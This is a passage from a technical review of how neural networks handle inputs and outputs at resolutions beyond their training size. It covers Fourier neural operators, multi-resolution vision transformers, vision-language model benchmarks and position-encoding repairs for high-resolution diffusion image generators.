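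Aliasing inside the network can make it harder for a model trained on coarse samples to work on finer ones. Nonlinear operations create new frequencies. Squaring a 6-wave pattern, for example, produces a 12-wave one. A grid of 16 points can carry only 8 waves, so the 12-wave pattern shows up as 4 waves, and the later layers learn to use it in that form. On a grid of 128 points it appears as 12 waves, which those layers were not trained to handle. Using fewer frequencies in the learned filters leaves room for the new ones.

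With the fault corrected and these settings changed, Duruisseaux and colleagues trained a network at 16 by 16 points and ran it at 128 by 128. Their pictures of Darcy flow show no stripes. They acknowledge that discrepancies remain at high frequencies.

Sakarvadia and colleagues ran their comparison on six kinds of hardware, including an ordinary processor and an Apple chip. The size of the errors varied widely between machines, but on every one the predictions departed from the true solution above frequency 8, the highest in the training data. They also tried different numbers of frequencies and a method for reducing aliasing in the nonlinear steps, but neither solved the problem. The smallest number of frequencies they tried was 8, which is already the limit of a 16-point grid, so they did not test the settings their critics recommend. The stripes look like a software fault, and better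 settings may well reduce the errors, but neither side has shown a network trained on coarse data that gets the fine structure right.

### When is it impossible?

Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, proved that no choice of network or software can guarantee success in general. In their construction the output is

G(v)(y) = f(y) · ∫ x v(x) dx

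where v is the input function, with values between a positive number a and 1, and f(y) is +1 or −1, chosen by an independent coin flip at each grid point y. The learner knows the whole input and the form of the equation, but observes the output only on a coarse grid.

One example is enough to learn the task on that grid, since dividing the output by the integral reveals every sign. At a point between the grid points, the true value is plus or minus some number c, with equal probability, and c is at least a/2. If the model predicts g there, its expected squared error is g² + c², which is at least a²/4. On a grid m times as fine, a share 1 − 1/m of the points are new, so the average error is at least

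(a²/4) · (1 − 1/m)

This holds however many training examples there are and whatever the model.

Subedi and Tewari trained a Fourier neural operator on this problem at 128 points. Its relative error was 0.007 there, 0.96 at 256 points and 1.23 at 512. An output of all zeros would have an error of 1, so the trained network did worse than that at 512 points. The coin flips are an extreme case, but Subedi and Tewari also tested a version of the Burgers equation whose solutions develop shocks, or sudden jumps. The error rose from 0.058 at 128 points to 0.16 at 256 and 0.20 at 512, and was concentrated around the jumps. They chose cases where they expected failure, so these experiments illustrate the theorem but do not measure how often failures occur.

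The construction works because the output can do anything between the grid points. Subedi and Tewari also proved a positive result for outputs that cannot change too quickly. The condition, called Hölder continuity, is that two outputs a distance r apart differ by at most c · r^α, for fixed c and an α between 0 and 1. If both the true solution and the network's prediction satisfy it, then on uniform grids in d dimensions

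error on the finer grid ≤ 2 · (error on the training grid) + 8c² d^α / N^(2α)

where N is the number of training points per side. The second term shrinks as the training grid gets finer. With α = 1, a training grid four times as fine makes it 16 times smaller. The bound does not grow with the density of the test grid.

Darcy flow satisfies the condition inside its domain under standard assumptions, so the impossibility theorem does not explain the errors that Sakarvadia and colleagues found on this problem. The positive result is consistent with those errors because it bounds the average error, and fine waves contribute little to that average in a smooth solution. A prediction can therefore meet the bound even if its fine waves are entirely wrong, and a frequency-by-frequency comparison detects such errors.

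The theorem concerns the grid on which a model produces its output. Stability when the input grid changes is a separate property, called discretisation invariance, and it can also fail in practice. In *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026), a network that takes boundary values as input had an error of 0.68% with the 669 points used in training and 3.15% with 1,004. In a second set-up, the error with 1,004 points was 1.44%.

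### What coarse data leave out

A standard way to move a signal to a finer grid is to take its Fourier transform, add zeros for the frequencies that the coarse grid could not represent, and transform back. Duruisseaux and colleagues point out that this adds no information. The result is the same function, sampled more densely. A model can do this perfectly, and so give consistent outputs on every grid, without predicting anything that only finer data would show.

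An S4ND network trained on 16-pixel images scores 88.8% when tested at either 16 or 32 pixels, so changing the grid does not lower its score. A network trained at 32 pixels scores 93.1%, and the 4.3-point gap comes from detail that the 16-pixel images lack. A classifier can often do without this detail, but a model that has to output fine structure, such as a fluid simulator, needs it.

Information missing from the coarse samples has to come from another source. For physical systems, one candidate is the governing equation, since a program can check a prediction against it on a fine grid without fine training data. Duruisseaux and colleagues recommend this approach, although Sakarvadia and colleagues got poor results with it. Photographs have no governing equation, but they show similar objects at many distances, and a low-resolution close-up can show detail that a distant view shows only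 at high resolution. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network could learn such relationships from coarse images and apply them at higher frequencies. Their experiments do not test this, and their frequency filter removes the components needed to represent the new detail.

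## Does training on many image sizes solve the problem?

Training on several resolutions was the most effective remedy for physical simulations, but it helped mostly at the resolutions used in training. Developers of image models use several forms of the same remedy, all of which work well within the range of training sizes. There is much less evidence about how they perform beyond that range.

### Ways to vary the size

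The simplest method resizes each training image to a size picked from a list. The patch width stays constant, while the token count and the apparent object size vary. ResFormer, a transformer from 2022, trains this way at 128, 160 and 224 pixels, with an added penalty when its predictions differ between sizes.

*FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) varies the patch size instead of the image size. Every image is 240 pixels wide, and at each training step the program picks a patch width from 8 to 48 pixels, which gives 900 to 25 tokens. All token counts share the same weights. Only the patch filter and the position table have to match the patch width, so the program resizes both at every step.

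Resizing the filter needs some care. One entry of a token is the dot product of the patch's pixels x and the filter's weights ω. Doubling the width of both by interpolation gives a sum with four times as many terms, so the entry becomes about four times too large. Beyer and colleagues write the enlargement of a patch as Bx, where B is a matrix, and choose the new weights

ω̂ = B(BᵀB)⁻¹ω

The enlarged patch then gives exactly the old token, because (Bx)ᵀω̂ = xᵀBᵀB(BᵀB)⁻¹ω = xᵀω. When a patch shrinks, there is generally no exact solution, but the same approach gives the best approximation for random pixels.

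Beyer and colleagues wanted one model that works at every patch width used in training. They also found that the model kept this flexibility after fine-tuning at a single width. After fine-tuning on a grid of 8 by 8 patches, it scored 81.8% on ImageNet with that grid and 85.3% with a 24 by 24 grid. The patches in the finer grid are 10 pixels wide, which is within the original training range, so this is not extrapolation.

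NaViT (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, *Patch n' Pack*, 2023) keeps 16-pixel patches and varies the size and shape of the images. Graphics processors work best on batches of a fixed shape, so NaViT packs the patches of several images into one sequence of fixed length. A mask stops tokens from attending to other images, and the network summarises each image separately. Padding typically makes up less than 2% of the tokens.

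ViTAR, from Fan, You and colleagues (2024), in *ViTAR*, also varies the image size but passes a constant 14 by 14 grid of tokens to its main network. A small module merges each 2 by 2 block of tokens into one, using their average as a query that attends to all four, and repeats this with the same weights until the grid is small enough. A 56 by 56 grid takes two rounds. The main network never has to spread its attention over more than 196 patches. Fan and colleagues trained it on five sizes from 224 to 1,120 pixels and compared it with two other small transformers:

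| Model | Training sizes | 224 | 448 | 640 | 896 | 1,120 | 2,240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 224 | 79.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% | 41.6% | 16.4% | 1.5% |
| ResFormer-S | 128 to 224 | 82.2% | 82.5% | 80.7% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 16.1% |
| ViTAR-S | 224 to 1,120 | 80.3% | 82.6% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 83.1% | 82.3% |

Most of this table compares ViTAR inside its training range with two models outside theirs. The last column is the fairest test of ViTAR, which loses 0.8 points there, at twice its largest training size. ResFormer gains 0.3 points at twice its largest training size and loses 11.4 at four times. DeiT-S, which was trained at one size, loses 3.9 points at twice that size. Training on varied sizes probably helps, but ResFormer also uses a position encoding based on convolutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training sizes.

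*MSPE* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the patch filter of an already trained transformer with four filters, each for a different range of image sizes, and resizes the chosen filter so that any image gives the same number of tokens. Only the filters are trained, for five epochs. This helps mainly with small images. At 56 pixels, a base-size transformer scored 77.9% with the new filters and 74.1% when the images were enlarged to 224 pixels instead. At 448 pixels, it scored 85.1% with the new filters and 84.9% when the images were shrunk to 224. The small gap at 448 pixels is unsurprising, because applying a filter twice as wide to an image twice as large has much the same effect as shrinking the image.

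### NaViT's test of position encodings

In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues tested how the choice of position encoding affects a model trained on many sizes. They trained base-size models for 200,000 steps on images with sizes drawn uniformly from 160 to 352 pixels. The images kept their original shapes, so size here means the side of a square with the same area. They then tested the models inside and outside that range without changing the position vectors. The baseline was an ordinary vision transformer trained on the same number of images at 256 pixels, which interpolated its table of position vectors for other sizes.

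One of the encodings, taken from the earlier model Pix2Struct, was a learned two-dimensional table with a separate vector for every pair of column and row. The alternative, a factorised embedding, learns one vector for each column and one for each row, and adds the two.

The factorised embedding can handle patches in the corners of large images that the two-dimensional table cannot. A training image can have at most 484 patches, the number in a 352-pixel image with 22 rows and 22 columns. A patch in column 31 and row 31 occurs only in images with at least 961 patches, so the two-dimensional table has no trained vector for it. With the factorised embedding, a landscape image of 496 by 240 pixels has 31 columns and 15 rows, so it trains the vector for column 31, and a portrait image of 240 by 496 trains the vector for row 31. The model can add the two vectors even though no training image contains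 both.

The factorised embeddings did better than both the two-dimensional table and the baseline, and the two-dimensional table did worst at higher resolutions. Dehghani and colleagues think the likely reason is coordinate pairs not seen in training. Adding the two vectors also worked better than multiplying or stacking them.

The comparison with the two-dimensional table is more informative because both models trained on the same sizes, whereas the ordinary transformer differed in both its encoding and its training sizes. The factorised embedding also depends on elongated training images, since a column beyond the widest of them has no trained vector. Dehghani and colleagues tried a second version that avoids this by using each patch's position as a fraction of the image's side. Every image then covers the same range from 0 to 1, but the vectors no longer directly encode the image's shape.

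### Encoders from 2025

Current general-purpose encoders mostly train at one modest size and add a range of sizes near the end. The main DINOv3 model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, trained for more than a million iterations on crops of 256 and 112 pixels, then for 10,000 more on a mixture of large crops (512 or 768 pixels) and small ones (112 to 336). Its version of RoPE gives the patches coordinates from −1 to 1 on any grid, which has the same effect as squeezing the positions, and training randomly rescales this range by a factor of 0.5 to 2.

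According to *DINOv3*, this short phase gave a small gain on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, accuracy fell slightly at low resolutions and rose at high ones. Scores for labelling regions and tracking objects began to improve with image size. The phase worked only with an extra loss that kept the similarities between patches close to those in a reference model, and without it, results on region-level tasks became significantly worse. For sizes far beyond 768 pixels, the paper shows pictures of the model's features, which look stable above 4,000 pixels, but gives no accuracy figures.

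*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) introduces two kinds of encoder for matching images with text. The first has separate weights for each image size. It is trained at 256 pixels for the first 95% of training, then at the target size with a resized position table. Without training on ImageNet's labels, the base-size encoder classified 79.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly at 256 pixels, 80.6% at 384 and 81.2% at 512.

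The second kind, NaFlex, is a single model that combines ideas from FlexiViT and NaViT. For the last 10% of training, each image keeps its shape, and each batch has a maximum of 128, 256, 576, 784 or 1,024 tokens per image. This part had to run 3.75 times as long to give every length enough examples, which lengthens the whole schedule by more than a quarter. The team also left out two of the training losses to keep the process manageable. They report that NaFlex works fairly well at lengths between the ones it trained on but does not extrapolate well.

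### Models that accept images at their native size

Vision-language models handle large images in two main ways. Native-size models turn each image into as many tokens as its size requires. Tiled models cut the image into pieces of a fixed size and usually add a small copy of the whole image.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,200 questions, with each image shrunk to 12 sizes from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. They measured average accuracy, the rank correlation between size and accuracy, the sum of the absolute changes in accuracy between consecutive sizes (ACE), and ACE divided by average accuracy. They concluded that native-size models reach higher peak accuracy but are less robust than tiled ones.

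ACE is a questionable measure of instability because it also counts steady improvement. The accuracy of MiniCPM-o, a tiled model, never falls from one step to the next, yet its ACE is 22.2 points. The last column below adds up only the drops in accuracy, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Method | 112 | 448 | 1,344 | ACE, points | Total of falls, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
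| Qwen2.5-VL | native size | 36.2% | 53.2% | 59.9% | 29.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-VL | native size | 36.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | tiles | 42.0% | 51.5% | 53.8% | 15.9 | 2.1 |
| InternVL-2.5 | tiles | 40.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% | 17.0 | 0.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | tiles | 36.3% | 50.3% | 58.5% | 22.2 | 0 |

Most of the ACE for the native-size models comes from their low scores on tiny images and their larger gains as resolution increases. With 1,200 questions, drops of a point or two are also hard to tell from chance. The benchmark does clearly show that resolution matters more for some tasks than others. In a linear fit, scores rise by 3.7 points per 100 pixels for reading text and by less than 0.2 for coarse perception.

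Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on spatial reasoning questions at mixed sizes. Its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, mostly because of a 15-point gain on the category closest to the training task. ACE barely changed, from 22.4 points to 22.0. They compared the model only before and after fine-tuning, so their results can't separate the effect of varied sizes from the effect of extra practice on the task.

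Res-Bench shrinks large originals, so bigger test images always contain more detail. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, enlarge the images without adding information, by factors of 1.5 to 6. Pixel scaling stretches the image, which spreads each object over more tokens. Token scaling places the unchanged image on a larger white canvas, extended in one direction or both, which adds tokens but leaves the objects as they were. Their main measure is the average share of originally correct answers that stay correct across the scales:

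| Model | Canvas extended in one direction | Canvas extended in both | Image stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 52.1% | 70.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 56.9% | 71.9% | 77.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.3% | 67.3% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.8% | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 86.6% | 68.3% |

Schild and de Melo describe attention dilution as one cause of failure. Their attention maps for a small Qwen model show attention spreading into blank regions after padding. The maps come from images for which padding had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so they don't show how common this is. The study's main comparison is evidence against dilution as the dominant cause. Doubling a canvas in both directions quadruples the tokens, while doubling it in one direction only doubles them, yet most models did worse with the canvas doubled in one direction. The unusual shape is more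 likely the problem, and Schild and de Melo attribute its effect to position encodings. They did not test this by changing the encodings, and a long, thin canvas can also change how a model shrinks or tiles its input.

In a separate check, they blanked out everything irrelevant to the question in high-resolution images, and all the models improved. Irrelevant content therefore seems to hurt performance more than blank patches do.

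Many answers also flipped from wrong to right. Llama got about half the questions wrong at the original size, but only 11.4% wrong under every condition. Schild and de Melo infer that most errors come from image processing rather than a lack of reasoning ability. Luck could explain some of these flips, because some questions have only a few possible answers. A model that guesses among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Guessing would also make some originally correct answers flip to wrong. Neither study relates its test sizes to the sizes each model trained on, so both measure stability rather than extrapolation.

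### A general rule or a wider range?

If varied training taught a general rule for handling size, models trained on a wider range should cope with sizes further beyond it. Fan and colleagues provide the closest test. They trained the small ViTAR on 224 and 448 pixels, then retrained it with one larger size added each time:

| Largest training size | 224 | 448 | 1,120 | 2,240 | 4,032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
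| 448 | 80.7% | 82.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| 672 | 80.6% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 76.8% |
| 896 | 80.4% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 78.0% |
| 1,120 | 80.3% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 82.3% | 78.6% |

Adding sizes clearly helps far outside the range, by 4.9 points at 4,032 pixels. But it does not seem to help models extrapolate further relative to their largest training size. At 2.5 times that size, the first model is 0.6 points below its best score in the table, and the third is 1.0 below. This suggests that wider training mostly extends the range of sizes a model can handle by raising its largest training size. The evidence is limited because the differences are small and nearly all ImageNet photographs have to be enlarged to reach these sizes.

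The registers in DINOv2 show a similar limit. Bruce found that their share of attention stayed nearly constant within the training range and fell above it.

Training on many image sizes need not take more compute than training on one. Dehghani and colleagues found that, at equal compute, models trained on sizes from 64 pixels up to a maximum did at least as well as models trained only at the maximum, even when tested at that maximum. Small images take less compute, so the model can train on more of them. Compute is a bigger obstacle to training on very large images. At 1,120 pixels, the base-size DeiT needs 863 billion operations per image, and ViTAR can train at that size only because token merging cuts the count to 49 billion.

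In these results, it is still better to shrink images above the largest training size to that size. The base-size ViTAR scores 80.4% on ImageNet at 4,032 pixels. At 1,120 pixels it scores 83.3% and uses about an eighth of the computation.

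## Why do image generators repeat content above their training size?

For a classifier, shrinking a large photograph to the training size usually works better than extrapolating. An image generator can't do this because it must produce every patch of the larger picture itself.

Most current generators are diffusion transformers, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. If x is the finished picture and ε is the noise, the partly cleaned picture at time t is

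x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

and generation runs from t = 1 to t = 0. At every step, a transformer processes the whole noisy picture as patches, which exchange information with one another and with the words of the prompt through attention. (It works on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network turns back into pixels.) In Flux, one token covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 4,096-pixel picture takes 65,536 tokens.

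### Where repetition and blur come from

*UltraImage* traces the repeated content in Flux and Qwen-Image to RoPE. Each RoPE channel turns by a fixed angle θ per patch, so it returns to its starting angle after T = 2π/θ patches. Suppose a model trains on grids 128 patches wide and one channel has a period of 128. During training, that channel gives every column its own angle. On a grid 225 patches wide (3,600 pixels), patches 128 columns apart get the same angle, and the network tends to draw the same thing in both places.

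To find which channels matter, the team slowed them one at a time. Slowing a fast channel blurred textures but kept the layout, and slowing a very slow one changed almost nothing. Slowing the channel whose period was closest to the training size, which they call the dominant frequency, removed the repetition. They fix the repetition by stretching that channel's period to the full width of the new picture. Qwen-Image needed this change in two channels.

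Periodic angles can't be the only cause of repetition. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which each patch attended only to a training-size neighbourhood, which keeps every offset within the trained range. The pictures regained meaningful content but had severely repetitive layouts, probably because distant regions could not exchange information and the model drew the subject separately in each. Older generators built from convolutional networks also repeated objects, which researchers attributed to the filters' limited reach.

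For the loss of texture, the *UltraImage* team blames diluted attention. Slowing a fast channel flattened the attention weights, and multiplying the scores by a constant brought the detail back. The team infers that a larger grid flattens attention in a similar way. A multiplier of 1.1 sharpened the pictures, but 1.2 made different regions inconsistent, because some heads attend widely to hold the layout together. They therefore give each head its own multiplier, based on its attention entropy H:

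λ = 1 + 0.3 · ((H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min))²

The most concentrated head gets 1.3, a head halfway between the extremes gets 1.075, and the most diffuse head stays at 1.

### How researchers score the pictures

The most common score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It passes generated and real pictures through an image classifier and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each group:

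FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, using a model trained to pair images with text. ImageReward predicts how much people would like the picture for that prompt, using a model trained on human judgements.

The CLIP score, FID and patch FID can all miss repeated objects. The CLIP score reduces the picture to one vector, so a forest with two owls may match "an owl in a forest" about as well as a forest with one. FID's classifier takes images 299 pixels wide, and shrinking a 4,096-pixel-wide picture to fit, by a factor of about 14, removes most of its texture. Some studies add patch FID, which is computed on crops and captures texture but not the layout of the whole picture.

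Rajabi, Roohi and colleagues (2026), in *AReA*, documented the problem by removing parts of their own method, which confines attention to local windows late in generation. They ran Flux at 4,096 pixels:

| Version | Visible fault | CLIP score | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | none noted | 29.71 | 1.32 | 6.37 | 148.5 |
| No tokens shared between distant windows | duplicated subjects | 29.11 | 1.32 | 6.25 | 161.3 |
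| Windows of fixed size | inconsistent regions | 29.78 | 1.26 | 6.43 | 152.2 |

They call the pictures with inconsistent regions unusable, yet these have the highest CLIP and aesthetic scores in the table. FID registers both faults, but the usual test set for large pictures, Aesthetic-4K, has only 195 prompts. That is far too few to estimate the covariance of the classifier's 2,048 features, which inflates every score. Results also vary between laboratories, so a lead of a few points means little. *DyPE* (Issachar, Yariv and colleagues, 2025) reports an FID of 195.7 for the unmodified Flux at 4,096 pixels, while *SEGA* (Rajabi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) reports 183.3 with the same version of Flux and the same prompts.

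### Three ways to slow the rotation

The standard fixes come from language models and change RoPE's angles at inference time. Let s be the new grid width divided by the training width.

Position interpolation (PI), the squeezing described earlier for classifiers, divides every angle by s. NTK-aware scaling, named after a theory of how networks learn called the neural tangent kernel, slows the channels by different amounts:

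θ′_d = θ_d / s^(2d/(D − 2)), for d = 0, 1, …, D/2 − 1

Here D is the number of vector entries that encode one direction, with two entries per channel. The fastest channel (d = 0) keeps its angle, and the slowest has its angle divided by s.

YaRN groups the channels by r, the number of turns each completes across the training grid. Channels with r above a threshold β keep their angles, and those with r below a lower threshold α are slowed by the full factor s. The channels in between get a blend:

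θ′_d = (1 − γ) · θ_d/s + γ · θ_d, where γ = (r − α)/(β − α)

YaRN also multiplies the attention scores, as discussed earlier. For pictures, researchers apply all three repairs to rows and columns separately.

The table gives each channel's period in patches for an example with 16 channels per direction, θ_d = 10,000^(−d/16), a grid that grows from 64 to 256 patches, and YaRN thresholds of 1 and 8.

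| Channel | In training | PI | NTK | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| d = 2 | 20 | 79 | 24 | 41 |
| d = 4 | 63 | 251 | 91 | 249 |
| d = 8 | 628 | 2,513 | 1,316 | 2,513 |

The dominant channel here is d = 4. PI stretches its period across nearly the whole new grid, which protects the layout, but it also makes the fastest channel four times slower, which blurs textures. NTK keeps the fast channels sharp but stretches the dominant period to only 91 patches. The new grid is 2.8 times that long, so the picture can repeat. YaRN protects both ends of the frequency range but is weaker in the middle, where the period of d = 2 only doubles while the picture becomes four times as wide. *ExtraVAR* found that shortening the periods of such channels made objects smaller and more numerous, and it reports the same fault in YaRN's pictures at large sizes.

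Measured results conflict on which repair is best. These are FID scores without any further training:

| Method | Flux at 3,600 pixels (*UltraImage*) | Flux at 4,096 pixels (*SEGA*) | Qwen-Image at 4,096 pixels (*UltraImage*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 206.2 | 183.3 | 86.9 |
| PI | 124.5 | 208.5 | 94.0 |
| NTK | 196.6 | 182.3 | 86.9 |
| YaRN | 186.2 | 160.5 | 96.5 |

PI is the best of the three in the first column and the worst in the second. The two studies used different versions of Flux, different prompts and different reference photographs, so the cause of this difference is unclear. On Qwen-Image, none of the repairs beat the unchanged model.

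The full *UltraImage* method scored 83.2 on Flux and 78.2 on Qwen-Image in the same tests. Most of the gain on Flux came from correcting the dominant frequency, which alone lowered the score from 206.2 to 107.8. The multipliers for each head supplied the rest. The advantage was much smaller when a competing team, Rajabi, Roohi and colleagues, tested the method on Flux at 4,096 pixels. They measured 169.4 for *UltraImage* and 179.8 for the unchanged model.

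### Changing the repair as the picture forms

A fixed repair has to work for both layout and texture, but a diffusion model determines them at different times. In natural photographs, the energy of a pattern with f waves across the picture falls off roughly as C/f², where C is a constant, while noise has equal energy at every f. In a partly cleaned picture at noise level t, the pattern has energy (1 − t)²C/f² and the noise has t², so the pattern rises above the noise once t drops below √C/(√C + f). If √C is 10, for example, a pattern with one wave emerges at t = 0.91, one with 10 waves at t = 0.5, and one with 100 waves at t = 0.09.

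Issachar and colleagues confirmed this order in a trained generator and built DyPE on it. DyPE starts with a strong repair and gradually switches it off, without adding computation. With PI, it divides positions by s^κ, where κ shrinks with t. If s = 4 and κ = t², the divisor is 4 at the start, 1.41 at the halfway point and 1 at the end. The early steps can then lay out the whole canvas, and the late ones draw texture with the angles the network trained on. With YaRN, DyPE lowers the two thresholds instead, so channels gradually return to their original angles.

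On Flux at 4,096 pixels, DyPE raised YaRN's ImageReward from 0.85 to 1.09 and lowered its FID from 192.2 to 186.0. Fifty raters compared pairs of pictures for 20 prompts and preferred DyPE to plain YaRN 87% of the time for structure and 88% for detail. In a test at increasing sizes, also with 20 prompts, image quality dropped sharply at 3,072 pixels for unmodified Flux, 4,096 for YaRN and 6,144 for DyPE.

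A test with more pictures gives a more modest result. Issachar and colleagues applied the repairs to FiTv2, a generator trained on ImageNet pictures of up to 256 by 256 pixels, and compared its output with the 50,000 validation photographs:

| Method | FID at 320 pixels | FID at 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.8 | 38.9 |
| PI | 11.5 | 118.6 |
| NTK | 6.0 | 36.8 |
| YaRN | 5.9 | 22.6 |
| YaRN with DyPE | 5.0 | 21.8 |

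At 384 pixels, YaRN supplies nearly all of the improvement, and changing it over time adds 0.9 points.

*ExtraVAR* applies a similar idea to Infinity, a generator that draws a picture in 13 passes over finer and finer grids instead of removing noise. Switching off the slow RoPE channels in the early passes made the picture repeat from top to bottom, and switching off the fast ones in the late passes blurred edges and textures. *ExtraVAR* therefore uses PI while the layout forms, moves gradually to YaRN during the middle passes, and uses YaRN alone for the details. In the late passes, it also sets a multiplier for each concentrated head so that the head's entropy, as a share of the maximum, returns to its value at the training size.

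Researchers ran Infinity, whose largest training size is 1,024 pixels, at 2,560 pixels and scored it with GenEval. This benchmark checks whether an image matches the objects, colours, positions and counts in the prompt. Its counting check detects duplicated objects, which a CLIP score can miss.

| Method | GenEval, overall | GenEval, counting |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| PI | 0.57 | 0.45 |
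| YaRN | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| DyPE | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| *ExtraVAR* | 0.70 | 0.57 |

YaRN scores higher than PI overall but much lower on counting, as expected if it draws too many small objects. DyPE may score low because it was designed for diffusion models and was applied here to a generator that works differently.

### Adjusting attention instead of positions

SEGA keeps the NTK angles and adjusts how strongly each RoPE channel counts in the attention score. Rajabi, Shaban and colleagues found the usual NTK rule too weak for pictures, so they square its correction. They then multiply channel d of every query and key by

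m_d = (size ratio)^0.08 · (1 − σ · s_d)

At each step, SEGA takes a Fourier transform of the unfinished picture and measures its energy at each channel's wavelength. The term s_d is negative where that energy is below average, so the multiplier is larger for weak wavelengths and smaller for strong ones. The factor σ is near 0 while the picture is mostly noise and grows towards 1 as structure appears. For a size ratio of 4, the first factor is 1.12. It applies to both the query and the key, so it raises the scores by about 25%.

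SEGA uses different multipliers for images with different amounts of fine detail, such as a misty lake and a crowded market. On Flux at 4,096 pixels, it scored an FID of 150.1 and an ImageReward of 1.26, compared with 162.9 and 0.66 for NTK with one fixed multiplier. SEGA can't fully compensate for errors in the angles, and quality still declines at the largest sizes, up to 8,192 pixels.

Rajabi, Roohi and colleagues instead change which patches attend to one another. In Flux at its training size, they found that the patches with the most attention lay 5.5 times closer to the query late in generation than at the start. In AReA's early steps, every patch therefore attends to a thinned-out version of the whole picture, on a grid about as wide as in training. In the later steps, it attends within windows that shrink towards the training size, plus a few tokens from elsewhere that discourage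 duplicates. No angle needs stretching. Their comparison at 4,096 pixels is the most recent to cover these methods:

| Method | Flux, FID | Flux, ImageReward | Qwen-Image, FID | Qwen-Image, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 179.8 | −0.72 | 167.9 | −0.13 |
| *UltraImage* | 169.4 | −0.14 | 155.3 | 0.69 |
| DyPE | 155.2 | 1.11 | 165.1 | 0.77 |
| SEGA | 150.6 | 1.27 | 147.4 | 1.45 |
| AReA | 148.5 | 1.32 | 147.3 | 1.48 |

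SEGA and AReA come from overlapping teams, and their results are too close to rank them on quality. AReA is clearly faster, taking 151 seconds per Flux picture compared with 319 for SEGA. DyPE's gains depend on the model. At 5,120 pixels, it improved Flux's score from 252.7 to 163.4 but worsened Qwen-Image's from 186.4 to 202.8 (lower is better).

### Pictures guided by a smaller picture

*Qwen-Image-HD* (2026) distinguishes methods that change positions or attention from those that use a low-resolution picture as a guide. Guided methods such as I-Max and HiFlow first generate a picture at the training size, then steer the larger one towards it. Because the model sets the layout at the training size, a good score is weak evidence that it can extrapolate.

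Guidance makes a large difference. *UltraImage* tested Flux at 3,600 pixels with and without a 1,024-pixel guide. With the guide, HiFlow scored an FID of 73.1, I-Max 72.0 and *UltraImage* 69.0. Without it, *UltraImage* scored 83.2. The guide improved *UltraImage*'s score by about 14 points, while the three guided methods were within about four points of one another.

Issachar and colleagues found that guidance helps layout more than texture. At 4,096 pixels, HiFlow had a better FID than DyPE (174.4 against 186.0) and almost the same patch FID (78.4 against 78.3). Combining the two lowered the FID to 169.5. Generating a small picture and enlarging it with a separate sharpening network gave an FID of 201.1 and a patch FID of 98.5, both worse than generating directly with DyPE.

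Studies also disagree on where extrapolation begins for Flux. Issachar and colleagues put its effective size at 1,024 pixels, while *UltraImage* gives a training range of 256 to 2,048 pixels. Results at 2,048 pixels may therefore not involve extrapolation.

### Training for sizes the model has not generated

FiTv2 trains on pictures of many shapes, each with at most 256 tokens, which is the number in a 256-pixel square. Wang and colleagues compared it with SiT, a similar-sized diffusion transformer trained only on squares of that size:

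| Method | FID at 320 × 320 | FID at 224 × 448 | FID at 160 × 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT, unchanged | 19.7 | 46.2 | 104.6 |
| SiT with PI | 8.6 | 82.5 | 133.5 |
| FiTv2, unchanged | 5.8 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| FiTv2 with NTK and an attention multiplier | 3.6 | 5.5 | 13.6 |

FiTv2's biggest advantage is on elongated pictures, which SiT was not trained on. The picture sizes in the table need only 300 to 400 tokens, so this is mild extrapolation. Shape also affects how well the fixes work. At 224 by 448 pixels, YaRN scored 21.4 with one scaling factor for both directions and 6.6 with a separate factor for each. Wang and colleagues report that adjustments without training fail at twice the training size. For 512-pixel pictures, they fine-tune 14% of the parameters.

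*Boosting Resolution Generalization of Diffusion Transformers with Randomized Positional Encodings* (Liu, Hou et al., 2025) avoids unfamiliar positions at test time by randomising patch positions during training. In its model, a 256-pixel image has 16 columns of patches. At each training step, the method, RPE-2D, draws 16 different numbers from a longer range, such as 1 to 64, sorts them and assigns them to the columns, then does the same for the rows. The network learns the order of the patches without relying on the exact distances between them. At test time, the method spaces the patches of a larger grid evenly over the same range, so every position has already occurred in training.

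The table gives FID scores for this method and for ordinary RoPE with the standard repairs:

| Method | Trained at 256, tested at 384 | Trained at 256, tested at 512 | Trained at 512, tested at 768 | Trained at 512, tested at 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unchanged | 16.0 | 28.4 | 20.6 | 45.8 |
| PI | 18.9 | 30.6 | 27.2 | 38.6 |
| NTK | 16.6 | 27.9 | 21.6 | 32.9 |
| YaRN | 17.0 | 19.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 |
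| RPE-2D | 15.6 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 25.4 |

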